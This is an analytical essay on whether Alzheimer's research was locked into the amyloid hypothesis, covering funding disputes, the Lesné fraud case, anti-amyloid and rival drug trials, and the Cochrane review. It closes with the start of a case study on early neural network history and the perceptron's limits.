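By then the hypothesis had serious problems. Brain scans, which could show plaques in living people from the mid-2000s, confirmed autopsy evidence that about a third of older people with normal cognition have plaques and a quarter to a third of people with dementia have none. Supporters could reply that plaques may appear decades before symptoms, so a healthy person with plaques may be at an early stage of the disease, and that a patient without plaques may have another kind of dementia. The second reply is somewhat circular, because the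 definition of Alzheimer's includes plaques. Herrup complains that the field has never agreed on a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

### What scientists say about being shut out

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in the health news outlet STAT, based on more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas differed from the dominant view. They told her supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had for decades influenced which papers the top journals accepted, who received grants and tenure, and who spoke at the main conferences. Several described the people in charge as a "cabal". Begley concluded that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor ill-intentioned. Its members believed the hypothesis and thought that concentrating on it was the surest way to a drug.

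In her essay, Neve describes reviewing funding applications for the Alzheimer's Association, which wanted the two reviewers of each application to agree on a score. She would give a non-amyloid proposal a 9, a reviewer who favoured amyloid would give it a 1, and the association would tell them to compromise. She says some of these reviewers were angry with the applicants and determined to deny them any funding.

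If Neve and the other reviewer settled on the midpoint between their scores, the proposal got a 5 and would lose to any application that both reviewers thought fairly good. This kind of scoring can exclude minority approaches without anyone organising it. Suppose half the available reviewers will mark down any proposal that leaves out amyloid, and one low score is enough for rejection. If reviewers are chosen at random, such a proposal has a one in four chance of avoiding them when there are two reviewers, and one in sixteen when there are four. Silberner reports that a single opponent can be enough to block a grant proposal or a journal paper.

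Begley quotes grant reviews that fit this pattern. Ruth Itzhaki, a molecular neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, had found herpes virus in the brains of people who died with Alzheimer's. In 2004 she applied to an Alzheimer's Association programme that funded work that might challenge the prevailing view. One of the four reviewers gave her scores of 10. Another called the role of infections a fringe topic, and a third scored her poorly because there was no conclusive evidence that the virus played a major part, although she had asked for the money to look for that evidence.

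Neve had trouble getting NIH funding after her 1989 paper. An official there advised her to include a "pro-amyloid collaborator", and renewing her grant took three years. The same official eventually funded it as a special case, even though its score was too low to qualify. In the late 1990s, private donors with no stake in amyloid gave her large grants. She says she would have had to close her laboratory without them.

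These accounts are good evidence that some reviewers and officials penalised work that left out amyloid, because Neve took part in the scoring she describes and scientists at different institutions report the same pressure. The accounts don't establish how common this was. Begley interviewed people outside the dominant view, who were the most likely to have grievances, and some of them were trying to raise money for rival drugs. But her sample may also have missed scientists who quietly left the field or never entered it.

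Funders also routinely reject applications on every topic. If a funder turns down four applications in five, a scientist who applies three times has about an even chance of being refused every time. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the hypothesis's originators, told Silberner that the NIH had rejected some of his amyloid proposals too, and denied that anyone had organised against other work. Nikolaos Robakis, a critic of the hypothesis at Mount Sinai in New York, is convinced that good proposals lost out to amyloid projects, but admits that nobody can know why a particular grant was refused.

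Khachaturian's account carries more weight than most because he helped build the field and used the amyloid discoveries to raise money for it. He told APM Reports that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis became the majority on the committees that reviewed NIH grant proposals and papers for leading journals, and that groupthink followed. Selkoe's views are harder to use because they have been inconsistent. He told Begley in 2019 that the field would be further ahead if it had done broader research. In 2022, after the anti-amyloid drug lecanemab slightly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, he told Silberner that greater focus might have produced the breakthrough sooner.

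Comparing success rates for amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality would provide much better evidence than any of this testimony. Li's study of NIH committees shows that the necessary records exist.

### How much of the money went to amyloid

The most widely quoted figure on amyloid funding comes from *Blots on a field?*, Charles Piller's 2022 investigation for *Science*. It reported that the NIH spent about $1.6 billion on projects that "mention amyloids" in the fiscal year that began in October 2021, roughly half its Alzheimer's funding. A project can mention amyloid for many reasons other than testing or applying the amyloid hypothesis, though people often read the figure as the share spent on that work. A study of tau might use amyloid scans to select its patients. The figure would also cover Neve's proposal to show that a different piece of APP kills nerve cells, and any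 project whose leader added some amyloid work to please reviewers, as Robakis says younger colleagues felt they had to.

The Alzheimer's Association gives a far lower figure in its 2025 statement *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths*. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had told Congress that for 20 years the NIH shut down every hypothesis but one. The association replied that less than 14 per cent of new NIH Alzheimer's projects from 2014 to 2023 focused on amyloid-beta as a treatment target. This figure leaves out research on how plaques form or how to detect them, much of which exists because scientists believe the hypothesis. It also counts projects rather than money, so a small laboratory grant counts the same as a large clinical trial. The association lobbies for this research budget and has an interest in defending how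 the NIH spent it.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piller | NIH Alzheimer's money for projects that mention amyloids | Fiscal year 2022 | About half |
| Alzheimer's Association | New NIH Alzheimer's projects with amyloid-beta as the treatment target | 2014–2023 | Under 14 per cent |
| Seaks and Wilcock | NIH Alzheimer's money for research on infections | Based on the 2018 project list | "Negligible" |

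The share that depended on the hypothesis probably lies between the first two figures. Neither figure covers the 1990s and early 2000s, when the scientists Begley interviewed say the pressure was already strong. APM Reports says that grant money in those years went overwhelmingly to amyloid, but gives no percentage. Raymond Tesi, who founded a company to treat Alzheimer's as an inflammatory disease, told Begley that in 2015 about 90 per cent of all public, charitable and industry spending was based on the amyloid hypothesis. This was his personal estimate, and many investors had turned him away.

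Seaks and Wilcock (2020), in *Infectious hypothesis of Alzheimer disease*, found that a negligible part of the NIH's $2.3 billion Alzheimer's budget went to research on viruses and bacteria, though they give no exact figure. Hostile reviewers are one possible reason for this. Seaks and Wilcock point out that very few microbiologists or virologists work on Alzheimer's, so the NIH may also have received few proposals. In 2019 the NIA announced a special interest in such proposals, which is one way for a funder to attract researchers who aren't yet applying.

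Infection research also shows how hard it is to divide this field into rival agendas. In one version of the infectious hypothesis, the brain produces amyloid-beta to trap microbes, and plaques build up when it can't clear the debris. Rudolph Tanzi, one of the amyloid hypothesis's strongest advocates, co-wrote a leading 2018 paper on this idea. Piller's method would count such work in the amyloid half of the budget, but an analyst interested in causes might well call it a rival to the amyloid hypothesis.

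### The Lesné affair

Since 2022 many people have blamed the field's long commitment to amyloid on fraud. The accusation centres on a 2006 *Nature* paper whose first author, Sylvain Lesné, was a young scientist in Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Supporters of the hypothesis already knew that plaques matched patients' symptoms poorly, and many suspected that the real harm came from oligomers, small soluble clusters of amyloid-beta. Lesné, Ashe and their colleagues reported that they had isolated an oligomer, Aβ*56, from the brains of Ashe's mice. Young rats injected with it had trouble remembering where a hidden platform was in a maze. No one had shown before that any single oligomer directly caused memory loss.

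Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, later noticed signs of tampering in Lesné's images. Many of the images were western blots, in which proteins separated by weight appear as dark bands. In one figure from the *Nature* paper, two sets of bands that supposedly showed different proteins were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Schrag and the image analyst Elisabeth Bik identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, ten of them about Aβ*56. Piller had independent experts check most of Schrag's findings, and they broadly agreed. Selkoe, who had reason to hope the work was sound, saw at least 12 to 15 images that he could explain only by manipulation. Lesné did not respond to Piller's questions. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

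By 2022, about 2,300 other papers had cited the 2006 paper, and yearly NIH support for studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" had risen from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told Piller that the paper gave the amyloid hypothesis an important boost just as doubts were growing. But $287 million is less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion that Piller counted for amyloid projects the following year, and many of the oligomer studies had nothing to do with Aβ*56. One of the paper's co-authors pointed out on Alzforum, a news and discussion site for Alzheimer's researchers, that several laboratories were working on other oligomers.

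The dates are a stronger reason to doubt that Lesné's paper caused amyloid's dominance. Years before it was published, Hardy's laboratory found the APP mutation in 1990, Neve's difficulties with the NIH began soon afterwards, and the company Elan created a vaccine against amyloid in 1999. Ashe wrote on Alzforum that no clinical trial had ever targeted the type of amyloid-beta to which Aβ*56 belongs. She has a reputation to protect, but other evidence supports her. Lars Lannfelt, whose laboratory in Uppsala developed the mouse antibody that became lecanemab, traces the antibody to a mutation his group described in a Swedish family in 2001. He found Lesné's central claim highly unlikely as soon as he read it.

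Several laboratories looked for Aβ*56 and failed to find it, but few published their failures. Piller attributes this to journals' lack of interest in negative results and researchers' reluctance to contradict a famous colleague. Selkoe was an exception, reporting in two 2008 papers that he could not find the oligomer in human fluids or tissue. Another scientist asked on Alzforum whether the alleged misconduct was a symptom of a theory that had become "too big to fail". That explanation seems closer to the truth than the idea that one fraud misled everyone. Experts are likely to scrutinize a result less if it supports what most of them already believe, whether or not it is fraudulent.

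The field has seen other misconduct. In 2024 the NIA removed Eliezer Masliah, the scientific director of its neuroscience division, after an investigation found falsified or fabricated images in two of his papers. But the genetic evidence had already been enough to make amyloid the favoured hypothesis without any fraud.

### Was the money concentrated, and were rivals starved?

The drug companies' spending was clearly concentrated. If 65.6 per cent of trials from 2002 to 2012 targeted amyloid, the effective number of targets was at most 2.3, however evenly companies divided the rest. The evidence that NIH funding was concentrated is weaker. Khachaturian and the excluded scientists agree that amyloid dominated its grants in the 1990s and 2000s, but the only solid figures come from later years and depend heavily on what counts as amyloid research.

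Whether viable rivals were denied funding has to be judged case by case. George Perry, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, proposed that amyloid came from inside nerve cells. He told Quanta Magazine that everybody hated the idea and that he gave up the work because he couldn't get it funded. In 2022 Nixon's group reported that amyloid accumulates inside nerve cells in mice, and that these cells then die and leave behind what look like ordinary plaques. The group also found such cells in human brain samples. These findings suggest that Perry's idea deserved a test, though they don't prove him right about the cause of the disease. If his account is accurate, he abandoned the work for lack of money rather than because of bad results.

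Nixon's own experience is less clear-cut. He told Quanta Magazine that his colleagues at Harvard in the 1990s were friendly but uninterested in his work on waste disposal in cells. He continued, and in 2000 his group published evidence that this system goes wrong before plaques appear. The infectious hypothesis lacked researchers as well as money. Randall Bateman, who runs trials of anti-amyloid drugs at Washington University in St. Louis, maintains that the field has continuously tested other targets and that most of the evidence favoured amyloid.

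Bateman's defence is most convincing for the early 1990s. It became weaker from 2007, when large genetic studies began linking the common form of Alzheimer's to the immune system, cholesterol and the handling of waste inside cells. The alternatives then had the same kind of genetic evidence that had first made amyloid attractive, yet scientists still reported trouble getting funding to study them.

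The shortage probably eased after 2015, when Congress increased the budget. Federal spending on Alzheimer's research quadrupled in four years to $2.3 billion in 2019, so it must have been a little under $600 million in 2015. Even if every project that mentioned amyloid in fiscal year 2022 was committed to the hypothesis, about $1.6 billion remained for other research, well over twice what the whole field had received in 2015.

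## Alzheimer's disease: what the drugs and the wider search have shown

Spreading research funding more widely would have helped Alzheimer's patients only if some neglected approach had worked better than the amyloid research it displaced. By late 2026, two drugs that remove amyloid had slowed the disease in large trials, and companies had tested several drugs with other targets.

### The antibodies that clear amyloid

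Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, and donanemab, from Eli Lilly, are monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins designed to bind to a single target. Lecanemab binds mainly to small soluble clusters of amyloid-beta, and donanemab binds to plaques that have already formed. Trials compared each drug with a placebo in people with early Alzheimer's disease, meaning mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia.

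Both trials used a scale called the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician scores the patient in six areas, such as memory and personal care, and adds up the scores. The total runs from 0 (no impairment) to 18.

*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* describes a trial in people aged 50 to 90 with evidence of amyloid from a brain scan or spinal fluid. They had an infusion every two weeks for 18 months. In the donanemab trial, patients had an infusion every four weeks for up to 72 weeks. Once scans showed that a patient's plaques had mostly gone, staff switched the patient to placebo without saying so. The lecanemab results below come from *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), a review of these drugs.

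| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Worsening on placebo (CDR-SB points) | 1.66 | 2.42 |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Difference | 0.45 (27%) | 0.70 (29%) |
| Brain swelling, drug v placebo | 12.5% v 1.7% | 24.0% v 2.1% |
| Swelling with symptoms, drug v placebo | 2.8% v 0% | 6.1% v 0% |
| Small brain bleeds, drug v placebo | 17% v 8.7% | 31.4% v 13.6% |

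If patients decline at a steady rate, each drug delayed decline by about five months. Someone on lecanemab would have the same score after 18 months as someone on placebo after 13.

It is uncertain whether patients would notice this benefit. Lilly's researchers counted a worsening of one CDR-SB point as meaningful for a person with mild impairment, and two points for a person with mild dementia. The average benefit of either drug is below both thresholds. But the thresholds apply to changes in one person, and an average benefit of 0.7 points could include some patients who benefited much more and others who did not benefit at all.

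Most of the swelling appeared only on scans, but some patients were seriously harmed. Investigators linked three deaths in the donanemab group and one in the placebo group to treatment. *Updated safety results from phase 3 lecanemab study in early Alzheimer's disease* reports no deaths related to lecanemab during the main trial.

### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a much less favourable review of these drugs. Francesco Nonino and colleagues pooled 17 trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants. According to its public summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, the drugs probably make little or no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months, and may make little or no difference to the severity of dementia.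 Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers advised researchers to look to other mechanisms for drugs that change the course of the disease.

Critics objected to the pooling. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, which has since left the market, and only two tested drugs that doctors now use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging failures with successes is bound to produce a weak average. Ross Dunne of the University of Manchester told the Alzheimer's Society (2026), a British charity, that five of the trials didn't require a test confirming that participants had Alzheimer's, and that about a quarter of the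 people in them turned out not to have it.

The critics are right about the pooling, but it makes less difference than they imply. To combine trials that used different scales, the reviewers divided the gap between drug and placebo by how much patients' scores varied. The pooled result on the CDR-SB was 0.12. Working back from the confidence intervals of the separate trials gives roughly 0.19 for lecanemab and 0.26 for donanemab. The two drugs in use therefore do about twice as well as the pooled average, but statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, points out that the benefits in individual trials came to about 2 per cent of the range of the tests, and reached statistical significance only because the trials were large.

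In Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, Nonino defends the conclusion by arguing that a statistically significant result may still be too small to matter to a patient. That argument applies to the two successful drugs as well as the failed ones. His senior co-author, Edo Richard, gives a different reason for studying other pathways, which is that removing amyloid does not correlate with clinical benefit.

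Richard's claim is harder to sustain. The antibodies that remove the most amyloid are the ones that slowed decline. Epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) summarises an analysis that found the same pattern within the donanemab trial. Researchers sorted 1,582 participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment, and the groups with less amyloid declined more slowly. Amyloid level accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between groups on the CDR-SB. That figure overstates how well amyloid predicts any one patient's decline, because averaging within groups removes most of the differences between people. Patients who ended up with little amyloid may also have had milder disease before treatment. Still, these results are evidence against the view that removing amyloid is irrelevant.

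The review is therefore a good guide to how little the drugs have done for patients so far, but it is less useful for deciding what researchers should study next. Funders need to know how good an amyloid drug could become, and they can learn little about that from an average that includes antibodies from the early 2010s. The two sides are closer on research policy than their quarrel suggests, since the Alzheimer's Society also wants more work on other targets.

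### How well the defence of the hypothesis holds up

*In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* makes an unusually thorough case that amyloid drugs could become much better. Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who formerly worked at SpaceX and Google and now works in AI safety, based it on six months of reading the Alzheimer's literature.

Schneider-Joseph defends a version of the amyloid hypothesis in which amyloid acts through tau. Amyloid builds up for 15 years or more without obvious symptoms. Most people have a little misfolded tau in the brain's memory regions by middle age, and enough amyloid makes it worsen and spread. The tau then kills nerve cells, and by that stage it seems to keep spreading even without amyloid. This would explain why healthy people can have plaques, why symptoms match tau better than amyloid, and why drugs that remove amyloid from people who are already ill help only a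 little.

Genetics is his main evidence, as it was for the field in the 1990s. He also tries to connect the rare inherited form of the disease to the common one. In both forms, amyloid first appears in the same brain networks and tau first spreads from the same region. Tau can misfold in at least eight ways in human disease, and both forms of Alzheimer's involve the same one. These similarities are good evidence that the two forms share their later stages. They make a shared cause more likely but don't prove one, because two diseases can begin differently and later follow the same course.

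Schneider-Joseph goes too far when he writes that he knows of no serious claim that the inherited mutations work through anything except the amyloid system. Rachael Neve and Ralph Nixon have both published evidence that a longer piece of amyloid's parent protein causes the damage. If they are right, an antibody that clears plaques would leave much of the cause in place.

He also argues that the failed antibodies provide little evidence about the hypothesis. Bapineuzumab, crenezumab, solanezumab and gantenerumab cleared plaques poorly, so their trials did not test whether clearing plaques helps. Dunne says much the same about the older drugs. Aducanumab's results are harder to explain this way, because it did clear plaques. It slowed decline by about 22 per cent in one large trial, but in the other, patients on the drug did slightly worse than those on placebo. Schneider-Joseph points out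 that patients in the unsuccessful trial received a lower dose on average. That may well be the reason, but a hypothesis is difficult to refute if its supporters can attribute each failure to the wrong dose, antibody or stage of disease.

He argues that half a point on an 18-point scale is a bigger benefit than it sounds, which many critics miss. Patients in these trials start near the healthy end and worsen by only about 1.5 points in 18 months, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely could gain them no more than that. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* opposes both drugs, but the average starting scores it reports, about 3.2 in the lecanemab trial and 4 in the donanemab trial, support him here. The percentage is therefore a fairer measure of the drug's effect on the disease, and the half point of what the patient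 gained in those 18 months.

The gain could become large if the slowing continued. A patient who declines 30 per cent more slowly takes about 1.4 times as long to reach each stage, which gives Schneider-Joseph's figure of 40 per cent more years at each stage. The follow-up results are encouraging but weak evidence. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports benefits that grew over three years. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026), a report from November's Clinical Trials on Alzheimer's Disease conference in Boston, says that five years of lecanemab cut the risk of moving to the next stage by 36 per cent. Both results rely on outside comparison groups rather than patients who were still on placebo. The lecanemab researchers used records of untreated patients, and the donanemab researchers used participants in a separate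 brain-imaging study, weighted to resemble their own patients. Patients who stay on a drug for years may be healthier or better supported than the comparison group in ways that weighting misses.

The donanemab trial supports his explanation for the modest effect, that doctors give the drugs too late, less than people often assume. On the trial's main scale, which has 144 points, donanemab slowed decline by 35 per cent in the two-thirds of patients who had less tau, compared with 22 per cent in all patients. But the difference from placebo was nearly the same in points, 3.3 in the low-tau patients and 2.9 overall. The percentage is higher mostly because low-tau patients on placebo declined more slowly.

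Schneider-Joseph also writes that a 30 per cent slowing proves that amyloid plays some causal role. The trials support this because patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug. But amyloid could speed up a disease that something else starts, in which case removing it would always have a limited effect. Schneider-Joseph predicts that by about 2037 a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow decline by at least 75 per cent in a placebo-controlled trial. He will consider himself refuted if a safe drug clears amyloid thoroughly before symptoms begin and decline still slows by far less than that. Karl Herrup complained that the field had never agreed on a result that would count against the amyloid hypothesis, and such a trial result is a reasonable candidate.

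A trial now under way could provide such a result. Lilly is giving donanemab or placebo to people who have early signs of the disease but no symptoms. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists 2,996 participants, a start date of August 2021 and a completion date of November 2027. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) still described the trial as exploring whether detection before symptoms would make it possible to delay the disease.

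### How the search widened

Schneider-Joseph doubts that an "amyloid mafia" kept other ideas out. He notes that in 2020 amyloid was the target in 35 per cent of phase 3 trials and 20 per cent of phase 2 trials of drugs meant to change the course of the disease. (Phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials are the large ones that regulators rely on.) He admits that he has no such figures for basic research, where most of the complaints come from.

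Jeffrey Cummings, a dementia researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), has counted the Alzheimer's drugs in registered clinical trials every year since 2016, so his figures cover a late stage of the search for treatments. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) and a UNLV summary (2026) both report his latest count of 158 drugs in 192 trials.

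| Period | What the figure counts | Amyloid's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Clinical trials | 66% |
| 2016 | Drugs in trials | 33% |
| 2020 | Disease-modifying drug trials, phase 3 | 35% |
| 2020 | Disease-modifying drug trials, phase 2 | 20% |
| 2024 | Drugs in trials | 18% |
| 2026 | Drugs in trials | 18–20% |

Over the same ten years, drugs aimed at inflammation and the immune system rose from 6 per cent of the total to between 18 and 20 per cent, and drugs aimed at tau rose from 6 to about 20 per cent. The Alzheimer's Association describes the pipeline as much more diverse. It is more diverse in that amyloid has lost its lead, but the effective number of targets may hardly have changed. Amyloid at 33 per cent and the other two targets at 6 per cent each contribute a combined 0.116 to the sum of squared shares used to calculate that number, while three targets at 20 per cent each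 contribute a combined 0.12. The larger change came earlier, when amyloid fell from two-thirds of trials to a third of drugs.

Deliberate funding of alternatives probably doesn't explain that earlier fall in amyloid's share. Congress began its big increase in Alzheimer's funding after 2015, and the share had already dropped by the time the new money could have reached clinical trials. Large trials of bapineuzumab and solanezumab had failed by 2014, so companies had obvious reasons to try something else. Part of the drop may also be an artefact, because one figure counts trials over a decade and the other counts drugs at a single date.

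Amyloid drugs' share fell after 2016 mainly because the number of other drugs grew. The two summaries put the growth in the total number of drugs at 35 and 40 per cent, so the 2016 total was between 113 and 117. Amyloid drugs therefore fell from about 38 in 2016 to about 30 in 2026, while all other drugs rose from about 77 to about 128. If the number of amyloid drugs had stayed at 38, their share would still have fallen to about 23 per cent. The increase in other drugs therefore accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the decline in share, and the loss of amyloid drugs accounts for the rest.

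The Alzheimer's Association credits the growth to sustained spending by the NIH. The timing fits, but the association is also asking Congress for another $187 million, and it doesn't show how many of the new drugs depended on federal grants. Its own programme, Part the Cloud, has spent more than $90 million on 83 projects and is meant to support diverse, high-risk approaches in early trials. The number of projects is large compared with the 158 drugs in the pipeline, but the association doesn't say how many projects led to a drug now in trials.

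Low cost also helped. About 35 per cent of the drugs in the 2026 count already have approval for another disease. Researchers know these drugs are reasonably safe, so they can start testing them sooner and for less money, which suits an approach with few backers.

The success of the amyloid drugs may also have brought money to competing approaches. Cummings attributes the variety of drugs partly to treatment successes that began with the anti-amyloid antibodies. BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease* says that the approvals restored some of the industry's faith that anyone could develop a drug for the disease.

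### What the other approaches have delivered

The most promising rival so far is diranersen, a Biogen drug that acts on the protein tau. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short strand of genetic material that blocks the instructions cells use to make tau. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Several companies had already tried antibodies against tau, but these did not slow the disease.

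Biogen's phase 2 CELIA trial compared three dosing schedules of diranersen, a drug that targets tau, with placebo for 76 weeks. It enrolled 416 people with early Alzheimer's who had never taken an anti-amyloid drug, according to NeurologyLive's *Topline Phase 2 CELIA Results Show Diranersen Misses Primary End Point* (2026). The trial missed its main goal, which was to show that higher doses worked better. The lowest dose did best, slowing decline on the CDR-SB by 26 per cent, as Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen presents Phase II CELIA data for tau-targeting diranersen at AAIC* reports. The higher doses had done better in an earlier, smaller trial, and BioWorld's *Diranersen shines on clinical data in Celia trial* (2026) notes that nobody has explained the reversal.

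At the Boston conference Biogen reported that after 96 weeks the benefit of the lowest dose had grown to 38 per cent, or 1.09 points. That is larger than either antibody's effect, but the evidence is much weaker. The neurologist Hanul Bhandari, quoted in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), points out that the later results come from an open-label extension, in which patients knew they were getting the drug. Some patients in the comparison group had also received a dose by then. And a company that tests three doses and emphasises the best one will tend to overestimate the effect, especially with only about 100 people in each group. The drug did lower tau in patients' brains and spinal fluid, which makes a real effect more plausible. A phase 3 trial is due to start in 2027.

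If diranersen works, its success will be consistent with Schneider-Joseph's account. In 2025 he called the drug promising, under its code name BIIB080, because in his account amyloid sets off the damage and tau carries it out. Success would show that funders should have paid more attention to tau, but not that the amyloid hypothesis is wrong.

Other approaches have failed or produced mixed results. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had not slowed Alzheimer's in two large phase 3 trials. AriBio tested AR1001, a daily pill that increases blood flow to the brain, in a phase 3 trial with 1,535 patients. According to pharmaphorum, the overall difference from placebo after 52 weeks was too small to rule out chance. AriBio emphasised a 31 per cent slowing in patients taking no other Alzheimer's drug, but a benefit seen in only one subgroup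 often disappears when researchers repeat the trial.

The best evidence for the infectious hypothesis comes from a birth-date cutoff in Welsh vaccination policy. Varicella zoster, the virus that causes shingles, is a herpesvirus that stays in nerve cells for life. In 2013 Wales began offering the shingles vaccine Zostavax, but only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. People born a week before that date are almost identical in other respects to those born a week after, so comparing the two groups is nearly as good as a randomised trial. Pascal Geldsetzer's group at Stanford found that vaccination lowered the risk of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by about a fifth. Nield (2026), in *Common Vaccine Linked to 24% Lower Dementia Risk in Major Study*, calls the evidence for Zostavax convincing.

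The evidence for the newer vaccine, Shingrix, is weaker. *Shingles vaccine linked to 24% lower dementia risk in older adults* (Williams, 2026) reports on a study led by Brown University in which vaccinated people had a 24 per cent lower risk of a dementia diagnosis over four years than unvaccinated people. People who choose to get vaccinated tend to be healthier and to see doctors more regularly, and researchers can only partly correct for these differences.

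The Welsh result leaves the cause uncertain. It covers dementia of all kinds, and a vaccine may help by stimulating the immune system broadly rather than by suppressing one virus. Treating herpes infection directly has had poor results so far. Researchers at Columbia University gave the antiviral drug valacyclovir to people with early Alzheimer's who had been exposed to herpes simplex, and reported in 2025 that it did not slow their decline. As with amyloid, the treatment may have come too late in the disease to help.

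### Whether the field was locked in

The claim that the field was locked in to amyloid fits drug companies poorly after about 2014. After the early antibodies failed, amyloid's share of the pipeline fell, and by 2024 more than four-fifths of the drugs in trials had other targets. The companies that persisted with amyloid produced lecanemab and donanemab, which are still the only drugs on the market that slow the disease. These drugs would probably not exist if the field had abandoned amyloid after the first failures.

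The claim is more plausible for academic research. Scientists reported trouble getting grants to study other explanations even after genetic studies had begun to support them, and there is no count of grants, comparable to Cummings's count of drugs, to check their reports against. Laboratory research from those years would have produced today's drug targets, so the pipeline may have widened later than it could have, though we can only guess how much later.

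Any delay set back some of the rivals more than others. Diranersen depends on antisense technology, which was not ready in the 1990s. US regulators did not approve the first antisense drug for a disease of the spinal nerves until 2016. More money for tau research might have produced a drug like diranersen a few years sooner, but probably not decades sooner. The shingles vaccine is a better example of lost time. Zostavax went on sale in 2006, and a funder interested in infections could have paid for a randomised trial with dementia as an outcome soon afterwards. Instead, researchers learned of the possible benefit from a date-of-birth cut-off for vaccine eligibility in Wales.

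There is a fair case that Alzheimer's research converged prematurely, and a moderate one that academic funding then became locked in. The evidence that this deprived patients of a better treatment is still weak, because no rival to amyloid treatments has yet convincingly slowed the disease in a phase 3 trial. A successful phase 3 trial of diranersen, or a randomised trial in which a shingles vaccine prevented dementia, would strengthen that evidence considerably. If donanemab prevents symptoms in the trial that ends in 2027, amyloid will look like a good target that companies tested for years in patients who were already too ill to benefit much.

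## Neural networks: a minority approach that was kept alive and then took over

Neural networks are a minority approach that eventually succeeded, whereas we can't tell from the Alzheimer's case whether keeping such approaches alive is worthwhile. Most artificial intelligence researchers gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s and again in the 1990s. A few continued with modest support, and neural networks have taken over the field since 2012.

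In the 1950s researchers had two main ideas about how to build an intelligent machine. One was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols, such as the words of a sentence or the steps of a proof. The other was the neural network, a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another. Programmers show the network examples instead of giving it rules, and a training procedure changes the strengths of its connections (the weights) when it gives a wrong answer.

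Frank Rosenblatt developed the best-known early network, the perceptron, at Cornell with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). At a press demonstration in July 1958, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of an image, and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it couldn't recognise a square that had moved, as Rosenblatt admitted in print.

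### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a study of what perceptrons could not do. They did so partly because, as Papert later wrote, they thought perceptrons were wasting the field's funding and energy.

The simplest example of the problem is the exclusive-or function, or XOR, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, the unit has to meet four conditions:

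| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The threshold t can't be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. Each weight has to be larger than t, so their sum is larger than 2t and therefore larger than t. The unit must then fire when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No set of weights works, so training can't find one.

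One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With both input weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is correct every time. Researchers knew in the early 1960s that hidden units could do this, but they didn't know how to train them, because a wrong output doesn't show which of the earlier weights caused the error.

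The theorems in *Perceptrons* go well beyond XOR. Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of fixed units that each took input from part of the image, and training could change only the connections from these units to the output. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether an image has an odd or even number of dark points only if at least one unit takes input from the whole image. XOR is the same problem with two points. Rosenblatt's first machine had 400 points, and each unit could take input from no more than 40. To determine whether a shape is all in one piece, some units must take input from more and more points as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

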